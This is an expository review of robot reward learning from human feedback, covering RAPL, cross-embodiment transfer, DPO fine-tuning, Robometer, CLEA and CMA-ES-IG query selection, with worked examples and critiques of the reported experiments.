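No baseline tests the reward formula in the same way. Direct reward prediction comes nearest, since it had the same pre-trained network and rankings, but it differs from RAPL in training objective and reward, and it had no expert demonstrations. A fair assessment of the claim that RAPL needs less human effort would count its ten demonstrations, especially when there are only 25 rankings. A person who can't operate the arm well may find even one demonstration hard to provide.

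Two experiments that Tian and colleagues do not report would separate these causes. One would freeze RAPL's encoder and train an ordinary reward head on preference answers, as SIRL does. If that worked as well as RAPL, the demonstrations and the transport formula would be unnecessary. The other would apply the transport reward to the embedding from the direct-prediction network. If that succeeded, treating rankings as similarity answers would add little.

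More recent work shows that optimal transport can also be useful with an encoder that hasn't been trained on human feedback. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a frozen video network and ten labelled pairs of clips. They used optimal transport to match unlabelled clips with labelled ones and copy the preferences across, then trained a reward on the enlarged set. Over four simulated manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate from 31.0% to 67.6%, compared with 80.1% when the extra clips had labels from the true reward.

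Here the human answers train only the reward and not the encoder, the opposite of RAPL. But the tasks were things like opening a door or a drawer, where success mostly means making progress. An encoder trained on general video may represent progress well enough but still miss a preference for moving two objects together. The encoder also processed whole clips, so it could detect motion, and it generally did better than encoders that see one image at a time.

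### Similar behaviour and similar reward

A SIRL answer says that two trajectories are alike in behaviour. A RAPL ranking only says how much the person likes each video, and two very different videos can be equally good or bad. Suppose three videos from the avoiding task have these values throughout:

| Video | Object's distance from the goal | In the forbidden zone? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Yes | −2.5 |
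| B | 2.5 | No | −2.5 |
| C | 1.0 | Yes | −3.0 |

In video A, the object gets close to the goal but enters the forbidden zone. In video B, it stays away from the zone but far from the goal. The simulated person is indifferent between them and likes a third video, C, least. Whichever of A and B is ranked first, RAPL's training pulls A and B together relative to C.

A person answering a similarity query would probably pair A with C, since both enter the zone and the object is in nearly the same place. SIRL's simulated person would also pair them, even if it weighted the features exactly as this reward does. With the zone counting for 2, the distance is 0.5 between A and C, 2.5 between B and C, and 2.8 between A and B.

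More rankings from the same simulated person wouldn't help, because replacing A with B in any triplet leaves the ranking unchanged. Training on these rankings therefore doesn't push the encoder to represent A and B differently. The encoder may still do so, since the pre-trained network distinguishes many things that don't affect the rankings, but training does nothing to preserve that distinction and may well weaken it.

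This hardly matters to someone who shares the simulated person's reward, but it does to someone who keeps an expensive espresso machine in the zone and much prefers B, or who has just cleared the zone and prefers A. If the encoder has merged the two videos frame by frame, neither new demonstrations nor a new reward head can separate them, so these people would have to rank another set of videos to retrain the encoder. At 150 rankings and ten demonstrations each, ten different preferences would take 1,500 rankings and 100 demonstrations.

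The same narrowness probably helps RAPL learn from so few answers. It only has to find the distinctions that affect one reward, while SIRL is meant to keep every distinction that might matter for some reward. RAPL therefore suits a robot with one lasting preference to learn. Tian and colleagues trained a new encoder for each preference, so they didn't measure how much an encoder trained for one would help with another.

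*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) trains a shared encoder on all users' trajectories, without preference labels, so that the encoder isn't tied to one preference. It then freezes the encoder and fits a separate reward model to each user group's preference labels. But because the encoder is trained without human answers, it again isn't guaranteed to keep what people care about.

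## Reuse on a different robot body and on physical robots

An encoder trained with RAPL reflects the preference behind the rankings, but it doesn't necessarily depend on the robot in the videos. This matters when a household replaces its robot, because people probably won't want to provide another 150 rankings of three videos each. The new robot's body (its "embodiment" in robotics papers) has different joints and controls, so it can't copy the old robot's actions, but it can learn its own way of doing the task from a reward that works for both bodies. RAPL computes its reward from camera images alone, so in principle it can score a video of any robot.

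### Rankings of one robot, a reward for another

Tian and colleagues tested reuse on a different robot body in simulation in 2023. In X-Magical, the two-dimensional pushing world, they trained the encoder on videos of a short stick-shaped robot. They used the reward to train a gripper in the avoiding task and a medium-length stick in the grouping task. For tabletop grouping, they trained the encoder on videos of the Franka arm and used the reward to train a Kuka, another make of arm. The simulated person gave no new rankings, and the task and the preference stayed the same.

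In all three tests, the new robot succeeded about as often as it did with the true reward, while its success rate was barely above zero with the competing rewards. The medium stick grouped the objects in about 80% of attempts, compared with 60% for the short stick, which is so small that it has trouble keeping two objects together. The gain therefore came from a more suitable body, not a better reward, but it suggests that the reward did not limit the new robot to the old one's performance.

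On the Kuka, RAPL's reward had an average rank correlation of 0.47 with the true reward, compared with 0.31 for direct reward prediction and at most 0.12 for the encoders trained without human feedback. On the Franka, RAPL and direct prediction had scored 0.59 and 0.38, so both lost about a fifth. By this measure, RAPL transferred no better than direct prediction, and its reward was better on the Kuka because it had already been better on the Franka. The Kuka success rates don't show that RAPL transfers better either, since direct prediction had already failed on the Franka. The X-Magical tests are more informative because direct prediction had been competitive there until the body changed.

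RAPL's reward still works after a change of arm, even though it compares the robot's video with an expert's and, in the examples that Tian and colleagues show for the Kuka, the expert is still a Franka. Suppose the arm's different appearance adds 0.3 to the cost of matching any two frames. In the earlier two-frame example, the good attempt's total would fall from −0.10 to −0.40 and the poor attempt's from −0.45 to −0.75. The gap would still be 0.35, so a constant penalty doesn't affect how the attempts compare.

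The penalty becomes a problem when it varies, for instance because the Kuka's elbow sticks out more in some poses than in others. An encoder that responded strongly to the arm might then give a bad push a higher reward than a good one. Maps of the important image areas suggest that RAPL largely avoided this. Its encoder responded less to the arm than the direct-prediction network did, including on the Kuka.

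These changes of body were fairly small. The Franka and the Kuka are both single arms doing the same job at a simulated table, so a reward that transfers from one to the other might still fail on a two-armed robot or a human hand.

### When the demonstrations vary in quality

RAPL's ten demonstrations all came from experts. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) studies what happens when some demonstrations fail. It builds on XIRL, which trains an encoder by temporal cycle-consistency on videos of several bodies. XIRL then rewards a robot for getting close to the average final frame, which makes sense only if every video ends in success.

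In X-Magical, the task was to push three blocks into a zone. Mattson and colleagues made trained robots' actions increasingly random, which produced a mix of successes and failures. They trained every reward on 200 videos each of the short stick, the long stick and the gripper, then used it to train the medium stick, which was in none of the videos.

They compared three kinds of feedback, all generated by a program from the true reward:

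- Pairwise preferences, with which they trained a network to predict the reward directly.
- Ranked triplets, with which they trained an encoder in much the same way as RAPL.
- Ratings, with which they sorted the videos into groups of similar quality, so that cycle-consistency training matched only videos within a group.

For the triplet and rating methods, the reward was closeness to a set of goal images that the experimenters supplied. The table also gives Kendall's tau between the learned and true rewards on 400 videos of the medium stick. Tau compares two rankings pair by pair and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

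| Method | Feedback on quality | Kendall's tau | Behaviour of the new robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | None | 0.78 | Best |
| XIRL, mixed videos | None | 0.61 | Complete failure |
| Classifier of goal images | None | 0.61 | Poor |
| Direct reward prediction | 5,000 preferences | 0.80 | Good |
| Triplet encoder | Up to 128,000 ranked triplets | 0.44 | Poor |
| XIRL within rating groups | About 600 ratings | 0.52 | Good |

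The triplet encoder did badly despite having by far the most answers. Tau was even lower, at 0.22, on the short stick, a robot that was in the training videos, so the new body was not the main problem.

Mattson and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the mixed-quality videos or their own use of ordinary distance instead of optimal transport. Mixed quality seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Tian and colleagues also ranked videos that ranged evenly from bad to good. The training formula may also be a cause. As printed, it compares the distance between the best and second-best videos with the distance between the second-best and the worst, whereas RAPL measures both distances from the best. If the three rewards are 8, 3 and 1, the second-best video is closer to the worst, but the printed formula would train the encoder to place it closer to the best. This may be a misprint,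 since the text describes the best video as the anchor, as in RAPL. Either way, the experiment changed too much to be a fair test of RAPL on mixed-quality data.

Direct reward prediction, which had failed on new bodies in RAPL's tests, did well here. It had 5,000 answers covering three bodies, instead of 150 covering one, which made the network more likely to ignore the body. However, the robot learned to push as many blocks as it could in one pass, and the reward gave it little incentive to return for the third.

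The small number of ratings is attractive, but the program sorted the videos into 18 groups, which people would probably struggle to do consistently. In the experiments that Stewart, Brown and Chater reviewed, people could reliably identify only a few line lengths. A five-point scale, which Mattson and colleagues mention as an example but did not test, would be easier.

Accuracy on existing videos predicted the robot's behaviour poorly, as Tien and colleagues had also found. XIRL on mixed videos had a higher tau than the version with rating groups, but the robot trained with its reward could not get a single block near the zone. The reward rose at the end of both failed and successful attempts, probably because training had matched their final frames.

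### Changing a policy without a simulator

In all these tests, a simulated robot could make thousands of attempts. That is rarely practical on a physical robot, and a simulator is of limited use for objects such as a crinkly bag of chips. For the extended version of RAPL, published in December 2024, Tian and colleagues therefore adjusted an existing policy on a physical Franka arm using comparisons between the policy's own motions.

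The arm used a diffusion policy. To train one, researchers add random noise to demonstrated motions and teach a network to remove it. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by its camera images, until a usable motion remains. Different starting noise can lead to different motions, so if some demonstrators picked up a cup by its handle and others by its rim, the policy may do either.

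Tian and colleagues used the same procedure for each task:

1. They trained the policy on 100 demonstrations that covered several ways of doing the task.
2. They recorded the robot's attempts and asked the end user for 20 rankings, each of three videos.
3. They trained a RAPL reward on those rankings.
4. They used the reward to produce 200 further rankings without human help.
5. They fine-tuned the policy on these 200 rankings by direct preference optimization (DPO).

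Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The usual approach is to learn a reward from comparisons and then search for a policy that maximises it, with a penalty for straying too far from the original policy. DPO gets rid of the search. The best policy under such a penalty has a known form, in which each motion's original probability grows or shrinks according to its reward. One can turn this around and calculate the reward from the change in probability:

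$$r(a) = \alpha \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)} + \text{constant}$$

Here a is a motion, π is the new policy, π_ref is the original one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for all motions that start from the same camera images. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant drops out:

$$P(a^+ \succ a^-) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ln [\pi(a^+)/\pi_{ref}(a^+)]}}{e^{\alpha \ln [\pi(a^+)/\pi_{ref}(a^+)]} + e^{\alpha \ln [\pi(a^-)/\pi_{ref}(a^-)]}}$$

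The preferred motion is a⁺ and the other is a⁻. The 2024 paper prints a slightly different formula, apparently because of typos. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences probable, as a reward model would.

Suppose the original policy grasps a bag of chips by the edge with probability 0.4 and by the middle with probability 0.6, and the user prefers the edge. At first π and π_ref are the same, so both ratios are 1, P is 0.5 and the usual penalty is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.67. With α = 1, P rises to 0.69 and the penalty falls to 0.37. With α = 0.1, the same change raises P only to 0.52, so training would push the policy further from the original.

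For a diffusion policy, the probability of a whole motion is hard to calculate, so implementations usually replace it with a measure of how well the network removes noise from that motion.

With this method, RAPL's reward only has to rank motions correctly. The comparisons involve only motions that the original policy produced, so the robot has less opportunity to find unusual states where the reward is wrong, as the feeding robot did. But DPO can't easily teach a grasp that the policy never tries, so variety in the 100 demonstrations is important.

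### A cup, a bag of chips and a fork

In the cup task, the user wanted the robot to use the handle and keep its gripper out of the water. In the chips task, the robot had to hold the bag by its edges so that the chips wouldn't break. In the fork task, it had to hold the fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl instead of dropping it.

Tian and colleagues tested each policy on 15 arrangements of the objects. For each arrangement, they sampled 100 motions from the policy, grouped them into four types and ran the most likely type. The user then judged the result good or bad. The table gives the share judged good.

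| Source of the comparisons used for fine-tuning | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 labelled by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL reward, from 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward prediction, from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward prediction, from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Transport reward with TCC encoder | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
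| Transport reward with R3M encoder | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Transport reward with MVP encoder | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Averaged over the tasks, RAPL and hand labelling both had a success rate of 0.67, compared with 0.27 for the original policy. The difference is roughly 30 successes versus 12 in 45 trials, which is unlikely to be luck. The smaller differences are much less certain. With 15 trials per task, 0.7 is ten or eleven successes and 0.8 is twelve, so RAPL beat hand labelling on the cup by only one or two trials. Its lead on the chips over the TCC encoder, which used no human rankings, is about as small.

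RAPL did worst on the fork, where hand labelling had the advantage. One possible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that a gentle placement and a drop share most of their frames, with the fork above the bowl at first and inside it at the end. The transport reward ignores the order and speed of the frames, so it may have scored the two similarly.

### Five times less human data?

The claim that RAPL needs five times less human data compares its 20 rankings with 100 hand-labelled comparisons. RAPL does need less, but each of its rankings involves three videos, while DPO learns from pairs. If the hand-labelled comparisons were pairs, the user watched 60 videos for RAPL and 200 for hand labelling, a factor of 3.3. RAPL's policy also learned from 200 comparisons, twice as many as the policy trained on hand-labelled ones, although RAPL's reward may have labelled some of them wrongly.

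Tian and colleagues also did not show that hand labelling needs 100 comparisons. They did not test fine-tuning the policy directly on the user's 20 rankings, without learning a reward. If that had worked nearly as well, the 200 computer-generated rankings would have added little. The comparison with direct reward prediction is cleaner. RAPL did better with 20 rankings than direct prediction did with 60 on all three tasks, although by only about one or two trials on the cup and the fork.

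Any reduction in the number of rankings matters on a physical robot. Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day, so collecting 20 should take about a tenth of a day. The 100 demonstrations take additional time, but all the methods in the table needed them.

This is the first evidence that RAPL works with human rankings and a physical robot. The paper doesn't say how many people gave rankings, so it gives little information about how results vary between users. The experiments also used the same arm throughout and learned a separate reward for each task, so reuse across bodies has been shown only in simulation.

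### Robometer's million trajectories

Another way to save a user's effort is to train one reward model on so many robots and tasks that it needs no new rankings. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million trajectories from 21 robot bodies, together with videos of people. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model pre-trained on images and text. Robometer takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the marker in the pen holder", and estimates how far the task has progressed.

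For a successful demonstration, the progress labels simply rise with time, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. This doesn't work for failures, since a robot may get halfway and then drop the marker. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to pick the better of two videos. They built the pairs automatically in three ways:

- A successful attempt beats a failed one, or one with less progress, at the same instruction.
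- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task.
- A normal video beats a version that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

No one had to provide new preference labels. On recordings from new scenes, training on progress alone gave a Kendall's tau of 0.31 between the model's final rewards and the order from failure to success. Adding comparisons without failed attempts raised it to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

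The new scenes came from three institutions and included six bodies (counting human hands), three of which were not in the training data. The strongest competitor, RoboReward-4B, had a tau of 0.50. Robometer reached 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's much smaller dataset, so its lead seems to come more from its larger dataset than from its training method.

They also report a correlation of 0.94 between predicted progress and time in successful videos. A model that only counted frames would score 1, so this result is limited evidence of the model's quality. The version trained on progress alone scored 0.93, although it was far worse at telling success from failure.

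Robometer's reward also helped physical robots learn. A Franka arm with a pre-trained policy improved from 20% to 85% success on one task after at most 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% using RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it improved from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. The Franka was well represented in the training data, so these results show transfer to new situations more than to a new body. The SO-101, a different arm that was not in the training data, learned two tasks from a mixture of expert and poor recordings. Its success rate with Robometer was 2.4 times that of the best alternative.

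Robometer transfers much more broadly than RAPL has been shown to, but it transfers a different kind of reward. Its comparisons record which video better completes the instruction, not which one a particular person likes. If one robot picks up a cup by the handle and another picks it up with a finger in the water, both videos count as successful demonstrations with a final progress of 1. The first kind of pair requires different outcomes, so training would not pair these two videos to teach a preference for the handle. Robometer therefore mainly represents task progress. In RAPL's simulations, rewards based on progress failed when the person cared about how the robot reached the goal.

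A user could write "pick up the cup by the handle" in the instruction, and training on mismatched instructions might help Robometer take that detail into account. But Liang and colleagues tested whether the model could distinguish tasks and degrees of success, not different ways of completing the same task. They also acknowledge that it can't sense contact forces and wasn't trained to recognise safety-critical states. A robot that squeezes a bag of chips too hard might lose no reward until the damage is visible.

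Further training can adapt Robometer to a new domain. Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters on about 11,000 robot successes and failures raised Kendall's tau from 0.44 to 0.79 and required only one graphics processor. But Liang and colleagues did not try fine-tuning Robometer on 20 rankings from one person. That test would show whether a model of general progress can also learn that a cup has a correct end.

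## CLEA: similarity inferred from the behaviours users try out

SIRL and RAPL both ask people questions whose only purpose is to train the robot. People setting up a robot for their own use already reveal something about what they want as they browse its options, and a program can record their actions without any extra effort from them. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) train encoders on these records in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (CLEA).

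The robot was a Kuri, a small wheeled home robot, with an added screen and backpack so that it could find things and bring them to people. It needed signals to tell people what it was doing, and each signal combined an image on the screen, a sound and a movement. To design a signal, a person looks through a list of about 100 behaviours, such as sounds, and tries some of them on the robot. Each try is an exploratory action, and CLEA treats the behaviours the person saw but didn't try as ignored.

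### From a list to thousands of triplets

CLEA builds a triplet from two behaviours from one group and one from the other, and trains the encoder to place the two from the same group closer together. If someone tries four sounds and ignores 96, the four tried sounds make six pairs and the 96 ignored ones make 4,560.

| Similar pair | Dissimilar behaviour | Possible triplets | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
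| Two tried | One ignored | 6 × 96 = 576 | 50% |
| Two ignored | One tried | 4,560 × 4 = 18,240 | 50% |

Four clicks therefore produce 18,816 triplets, and 97% of them pair two ignored sounds. The last column comes from the sampling rule in the paper's appendix. Before each draw, the training program in effect chooses with equal probability whether the similar pair will come from the tried or the ignored behaviours. Any one triplet with two tried sounds is therefore drawn about 32 times as often as any one with two ignored sounds. The loss is the same as SIRL's.

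The number of triplets greatly overstates the amount of information, because all 18,816 come from a single division of the list into two groups. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four sounds from 100, so knowing which four someone tried gives at most 22 bits. That is still a lot for four clicks, about as much as 14 similarity queries can provide.

### Do ignored behaviours resemble each other?

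The sounds someone tries plausibly have something in common, because the person picked them for one purpose. There is much less reason to think the ignored sounds are alike. Someone looking for a gentle chime will ignore both a siren and a dog's bark, and CLEA will then train the encoder to place the siren closer to the bark than to a chime. RAPL avoids a similar comparison because it never trains the encoder to pull the two worst videos in a ranking together.

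People also ignore behaviours they would have liked. Suppose the list contains 20 chimes and 80 other sounds, and the person tries four chimes and then stops. With the coin flip, the training draws divide up as follows:

- In 42% of draws, two tried chimes are closer to each other than to a sound that isn't a chime, which is correct.
- In 35%, two sounds that aren't chimes are closer to each other than to a chime, which may or may not be correct.
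- In 14%, an untried chime is closer to some other sound than to a tried chime, which is wrong.
- In the remaining 10% or so, all three sounds are chimes, and the triplet is uninformative.

Without the coin flip, the clearly correct triplets would make up under 3% of the draws and the clearly wrong ones 27%, so the method relies heavily on this sampling rule.

Data from many people should also help. The wrong triplets depend on which chimes each person skipped, which will vary, but the same chimes will often be tried together. If one person tries the siren and an alarm bell but not the bark, the siren and the bark also begin to separate. But if every user ignores both, no triplet will separate them. Training only on the triplets with two tried behaviours would show whether the ignored pairs help.

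Users don't necessarily like the behaviours they try, since they may start almost at random and get closer to what they want as they go. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić tested this by giving later actions more weight in training. A robot learned preferences faster using features trained with this weighting in 23 of 45 comparisons, and faster without it in the other 22. With the smallest embeddings, the weighted version was faster in seven of nine comparisons, which could easily be chance (p = .09). Early exploration therefore seems about as useful as late exploration, at least when averaged over a group of users.

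### What 25 people provided

The researchers collected the exploratory actions from 25 students at the local university, aged 19 to 43. Each student designed four signals for Kuri, with no time limit. There was one for when it was idle, one for when it was searching for an item, one for when it had the item in its backpack, and one for when it had information about where the item was.

Participants then used the robot they had customized. They worked on a word search with ten hidden words, but the sheet listed only seven. The other three were on labels attached to a stapler, a salt shaker and a doorstop, which Kuri had to find. The stapler was too big for the backpack, so Kuri had to signal that it had information and get the participant to come and look. Participants therefore had a practical reason to want signals they would notice and understand while busy with the word search.

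Participants performed about 73 exploratory actions each, or roughly 1,800 in total. An action took about 9 seconds, compared with 27 seconds to answer a query. At those rates, a person could answer about 24 queries in the 11 minutes that 73 actions take. The difference in burden is probably larger than the difference in time, because people explore for their own benefit anyway. But the researchers trained a separate encoder for each combination of signal and kind of behaviour. If the actions were spread evenly over the four signals and three kinds of behaviour, each encoder had only about 150 actions to learn from, or six per person.

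Unlike SIRL's participants, CLEA's participants received no explanation of which features mattered, and they could design any signal they liked for any reason. This makes CLEA a better test than SIRL of whether a robot can learn features that nobody has named.

### The evaluation with 42 new people

A different group of 42 students, aged 18 to 32, ranked images, sounds and movements for the robot. Their median familiarity with robotics was 3 on a scale from 1 (novice) to 9 (expert), so they were less technical than SIRL's participants. The researchers used the rankings to compare seven kinds of features. Three came from versions of CLEA trained on triplets alone, on triplets plus an autoencoder's reconstruction loss, and on triplets plus a VAE's two losses. The others came from a random network, a pretrained network, an ordinary autoencoder and a VAE. All the encoders were frozen while the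 robot learned each person's reward.

The researchers based their measures on the four criteria of Bobu, Peng and colleagues. They measured completeness by test preference accuracy (TPA), using a reward network with two hidden layers.

For simplicity, they fitted a linear reward to 100 simulated choices between pairs. After each choice they calculated the alignment, which is the cosine similarity between the estimated and target weights (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated). The score is based on the area under the alignment curve, so features that let the robot learn quickly score higher. They repeated this for embeddings of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 numbers. Minimality was the score for the smallest embedding, since features that work with only eight numbers have little room for irrelevant information.

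The table gives the results for the three versions of CLEA. The last column of accuracies and alignments is the hardest to explain.

| Measure | Training | Images | Sounds | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (TPA) | CLEA | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.976 |
| | CLEA + autoencoder | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.979 |
| | CLEA + VAE | 0.810 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| Alignment, 8 numbers | CLEA | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
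| | CLEA + autoencoder | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| | CLEA + VAE | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

For images, CLEA alone and CLEA with an autoencoder were both significantly more accurate than all the features trained without human data. For sounds, only CLEA with an autoencoder was more accurate than every other method. For movements, no two methods differed significantly, and random features tied for the highest accuracy.

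A version of CLEA came first on simplicity in 13 of the 15 combinations of behaviour and embedding size. The versions with an autoencoder and with a VAE came first in six each, while CLEA without a self-supervised loss came first in only one, movements with an eight-number embedding. The other two combinations also seem to have been for movements, where an ordinary autoencoder did better.

Of the measures, explainability fits its name least well. The researchers generated signals from each method's features, and participants chose their favourites. CLEA was the only method whose signals they chose significantly more often than chance (16 times, p < .001). This is good evidence that CLEA features lead to signals people like, but the test barely measures whether people can inspect what the robot has learned, which is what Bobu, Peng and colleagues meant by explainability.

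Some examples in the appendix come closer to that meaning. The researchers took an image a user had chosen and looked up its nearest neighbour in each embedding. For a map-like image that signalled searching, the self-supervised encoders returned pictures with a similar arrangement of squares, while the CLEA encoders returned other maps. For an image that signalled that the robot had an item, the CLEA encoders returned containers, while the self-supervised ones returned pictures unrelated to holding anything. For a light bulb, however, the ordinary autoencoder returned another light bulb, while CLEA returned books or a location pin.

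### When a self-supervised loss helps

In SIRL, the VAE only pre-trained the encoder, so later training on the triplets could overwrite what the encoder had learned. The combined versions of CLEA use the triplet and reconstruction losses together throughout training, so the encoder has to fit the triplets while keeping enough information to reconstruct the behaviour.

For images and sounds, reconstruction seems to make up for the weakness of the triplets. It trains the encoder to distinguish a siren from a bark even if every user ignored both. A new user who cares about the difference can then express it through the reward.

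The benefit depends on the self-supervised loss and the measure. With sounds, adding a VAE gave the best alignment for eight-number embeddings but the worst accuracy of the three versions. One possible reason for the low accuracy is the weight on the VAE's second term, which pulls every embedding towards the same bell curve. The researchers set this weight to 1 for images and 10 for sounds and movements. SIRL used 0.01, although the weights aren't directly comparable because the reconstruction errors may be on different scales.

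Movement is different because behaviours with opposite meanings, such as fear and excitement, can involve similar joint positions. An autoencoder can place a fearful movement next to an excited one and still reconstruct both with little error, but few people would accept one in place of the other. Training for reconstruction then conflicts with training on the triplets. With an embedding of eight numbers, adding the autoencoder cut alignment from 0.29 to 0.09, and adding the VAE cut it to zero. With 128 numbers, alignment was 0.41 with neither, 0.34 with the autoencoder and 0.42 with the VAE, so the conflict mostly disappears when the encoder has room for both kinds of information. The alignment scores fit this explanation, but accuracy doesn't show the same harm, since adding the autoencoder left it practically unchanged on movements.

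The success of random features is harder to explain. A movement is only a short series of joint positions, so an untrained network may preserve most of the information in it for the reward network to use. In another test, the researchers trained a randomly initialized network together with the reward on each user's own rankings. Accuracy on movements was 0.569, not far above guessing. A frozen random network did as well as CLEA, so the low accuracy came from training the features on too few answers, not from the random start.

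This test is also the study's closest equivalent to SIRL's Random baseline, which could also change during reward learning. Learning everything from one person's ten ranking tasks worked quite well for images and sounds, with accuracies of 0.938 and 0.902. CLEA's best version, which uses an autoencoder, was less than four percentage points higher on each, at 0.973 and 0.940 in the same comparison. Learning from the ranking tasks alone also beat the self-supervised features on both.

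The alignment scores deserve some caution. For sounds, CLEA with an autoencoder scored 0.34, 0.01, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.23 as the embedding grew from 8 to 128 numbers, and there is no obvious reason why 16 and 64 numbers should do so much worse than the sizes on either side. Also for sounds, weighting later actions more heavily lowered the eight-number score of CLEA with a VAE from 0.52 to 0.28. Such large differences between nearly identical set-ups suggest that random variation between training runs may matter about as much as the choice of loss. The reported significance levels don't rule this out, because the researchers could repeat the simulated choices as often as they liked, and with enough repetitions almost any difference between two encoders becomes significant. Retraining each encoder several times would help show which differences are real.

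### What carries over to new people

CLEA provides stronger evidence than SIRL that one group's similarity data can help another. The researchers tested the features on 42 people who had contributed no exploratory actions, rather than leaving out one person at a time. They also chose the margin and the weight on the VAE's second term using queries from the customization sessions, so they didn't tune either setting on those 42 people.

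The new people were also students from the same university, and they judged the same kinds of signals for the same robot. An older person with poor hearing might care about aspects of a sound that no student had explored.

The study shows that useful similarity labels can come from what people do while customizing a robot. No group answered explicit similarity queries, so the study can't show how the two kinds of label compare. One answer to a query like SIRL's is probably more reliable than a triplet of two ignored behaviours and a tried one, but it takes longer to get. It is unknown which method makes better use of ten minutes of a user's time. The study also didn't test hand-made features, such as the pitch and loudness of a sound or the speed of a movement, which would be easy to compute and might work well.

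It is also unclear how to collect exploratory actions for manipulation. Someone can try a sound in a few seconds, and a bad one does no harm. Trying out ways to carry a full mug past a laptop takes longer, and some of them could spill the drink on the laptop. A simulator or a library of recorded videos could get around this, but the user would then be judging a recording, which SIRL's participants found difficult.

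### Choosing which behaviours to show next

Once the encoder is frozen, the robot still has to learn each new person's weights, and it can choose which behaviours to ask about. Dennler has worked on this problem with Bobu and others. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CMA-ES-IG, and *Improving through Interaction* (March 2026) tests it on a wider range of representations. The method combines two older ways of choosing queries, which fail for different reasons.

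One is to maximise information gain. The robot assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. It then looks for the set of behaviours Q with the highest value of

$$H(\tilde{Q} \mid Q, \hat{\omega}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(\tilde{Q} \mid Q, \omega)\big]$$

Here Q̃ is the person's ranking, ω̂ is the robot's best estimate of the weights, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the ranking from its current estimate. The second term is small when a person with any definite set of weights would find the ranking easy. The best queries therefore contain behaviours that the robot rates equally but that are far apart in the embedding.

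That is efficient, but it discourages the person. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, every behaviour lies within a distance of 1 from the origin, and the person's true weights are (1, 0). The best behaviour is (1, 0), with a reward of 1. After some questions, the robot's estimate is only 10 degrees off. The robot then shows the two behaviours farthest apart among those it rates equally, which are about (−0.17, 0.98) and (0.17, −0.98), with true rewards of −0.17 and 0.17. The answer will improve the estimate further, but the robot is still showing two mediocre behaviours when it has almost worked out what the person wants.

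The other approach is an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. It samples behaviours from a normal distribution over the embedding, asks the person to rank them, and moves the distribution towards those ranked highest. It also widens the distribution in directions that have brought improvement. The suggestions get better but tend to be close together. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the better of two behaviours only 52% of the time if their rewards differ by 0.1. Rankings of near-identical behaviours are therefore mostly noise, which can move the distribution in the wrong direction.

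CMA-ES-IG still draws points from the moving cloud, but many more than it will show. It uses K-means to group them into one cluster for each behaviour in the query, and shows the centre of each cluster. The person therefore compares behaviours that are reasonably far apart and, on average, improving. A cluster's centre is only a point in the embedding, so in the robot simulations the program showed the nearest behaviour from an existing collection.

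*Improving through Interaction* first compares the three methods in an idealised space, with 100 simulated people who each rank four behaviours 30 times. The table gives the average alignment over the session and the average reward of the behaviours shown.

| Numbers in the embedding | Alignment: information gain | Alignment: CMA-ES | Alignment: CMA-ES-IG | Reward shown: CMA-ES | Reward shown: CMA-ES-IG |
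|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Information gain chose behaviours with an average reward of 0.00 at every embedding size, as expected from the geometry. It learned the weights best in small embeddings and worst in large ones. With 32-number embeddings, it took over six seconds to choose a query, compared with about five milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG.

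All three methods got much worse as the embedding grew. The minimality criterion therefore matters in practice, because each extra number in the embedding adds a weight that has to be learned from the person's answers. If accuracy were all that mattered, a designer with a compact encoder like SIRL's, which outputs six numbers, could reasonably use information gain. A linear reward would be harder to learn with any of these methods from the 32 numbers that RAPL's encoder produces for each frame.

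### Six learned and designed spaces

The remaining experiments covered four simulated tasks and two physical robots, each with a different representation.

| Task | Representation | Alignment with CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | Untrained random network | 0.92 |
| Driving past another car | VAE | 0.93 |
| Designing a robot's face | Four hand-made features | 0.95 |
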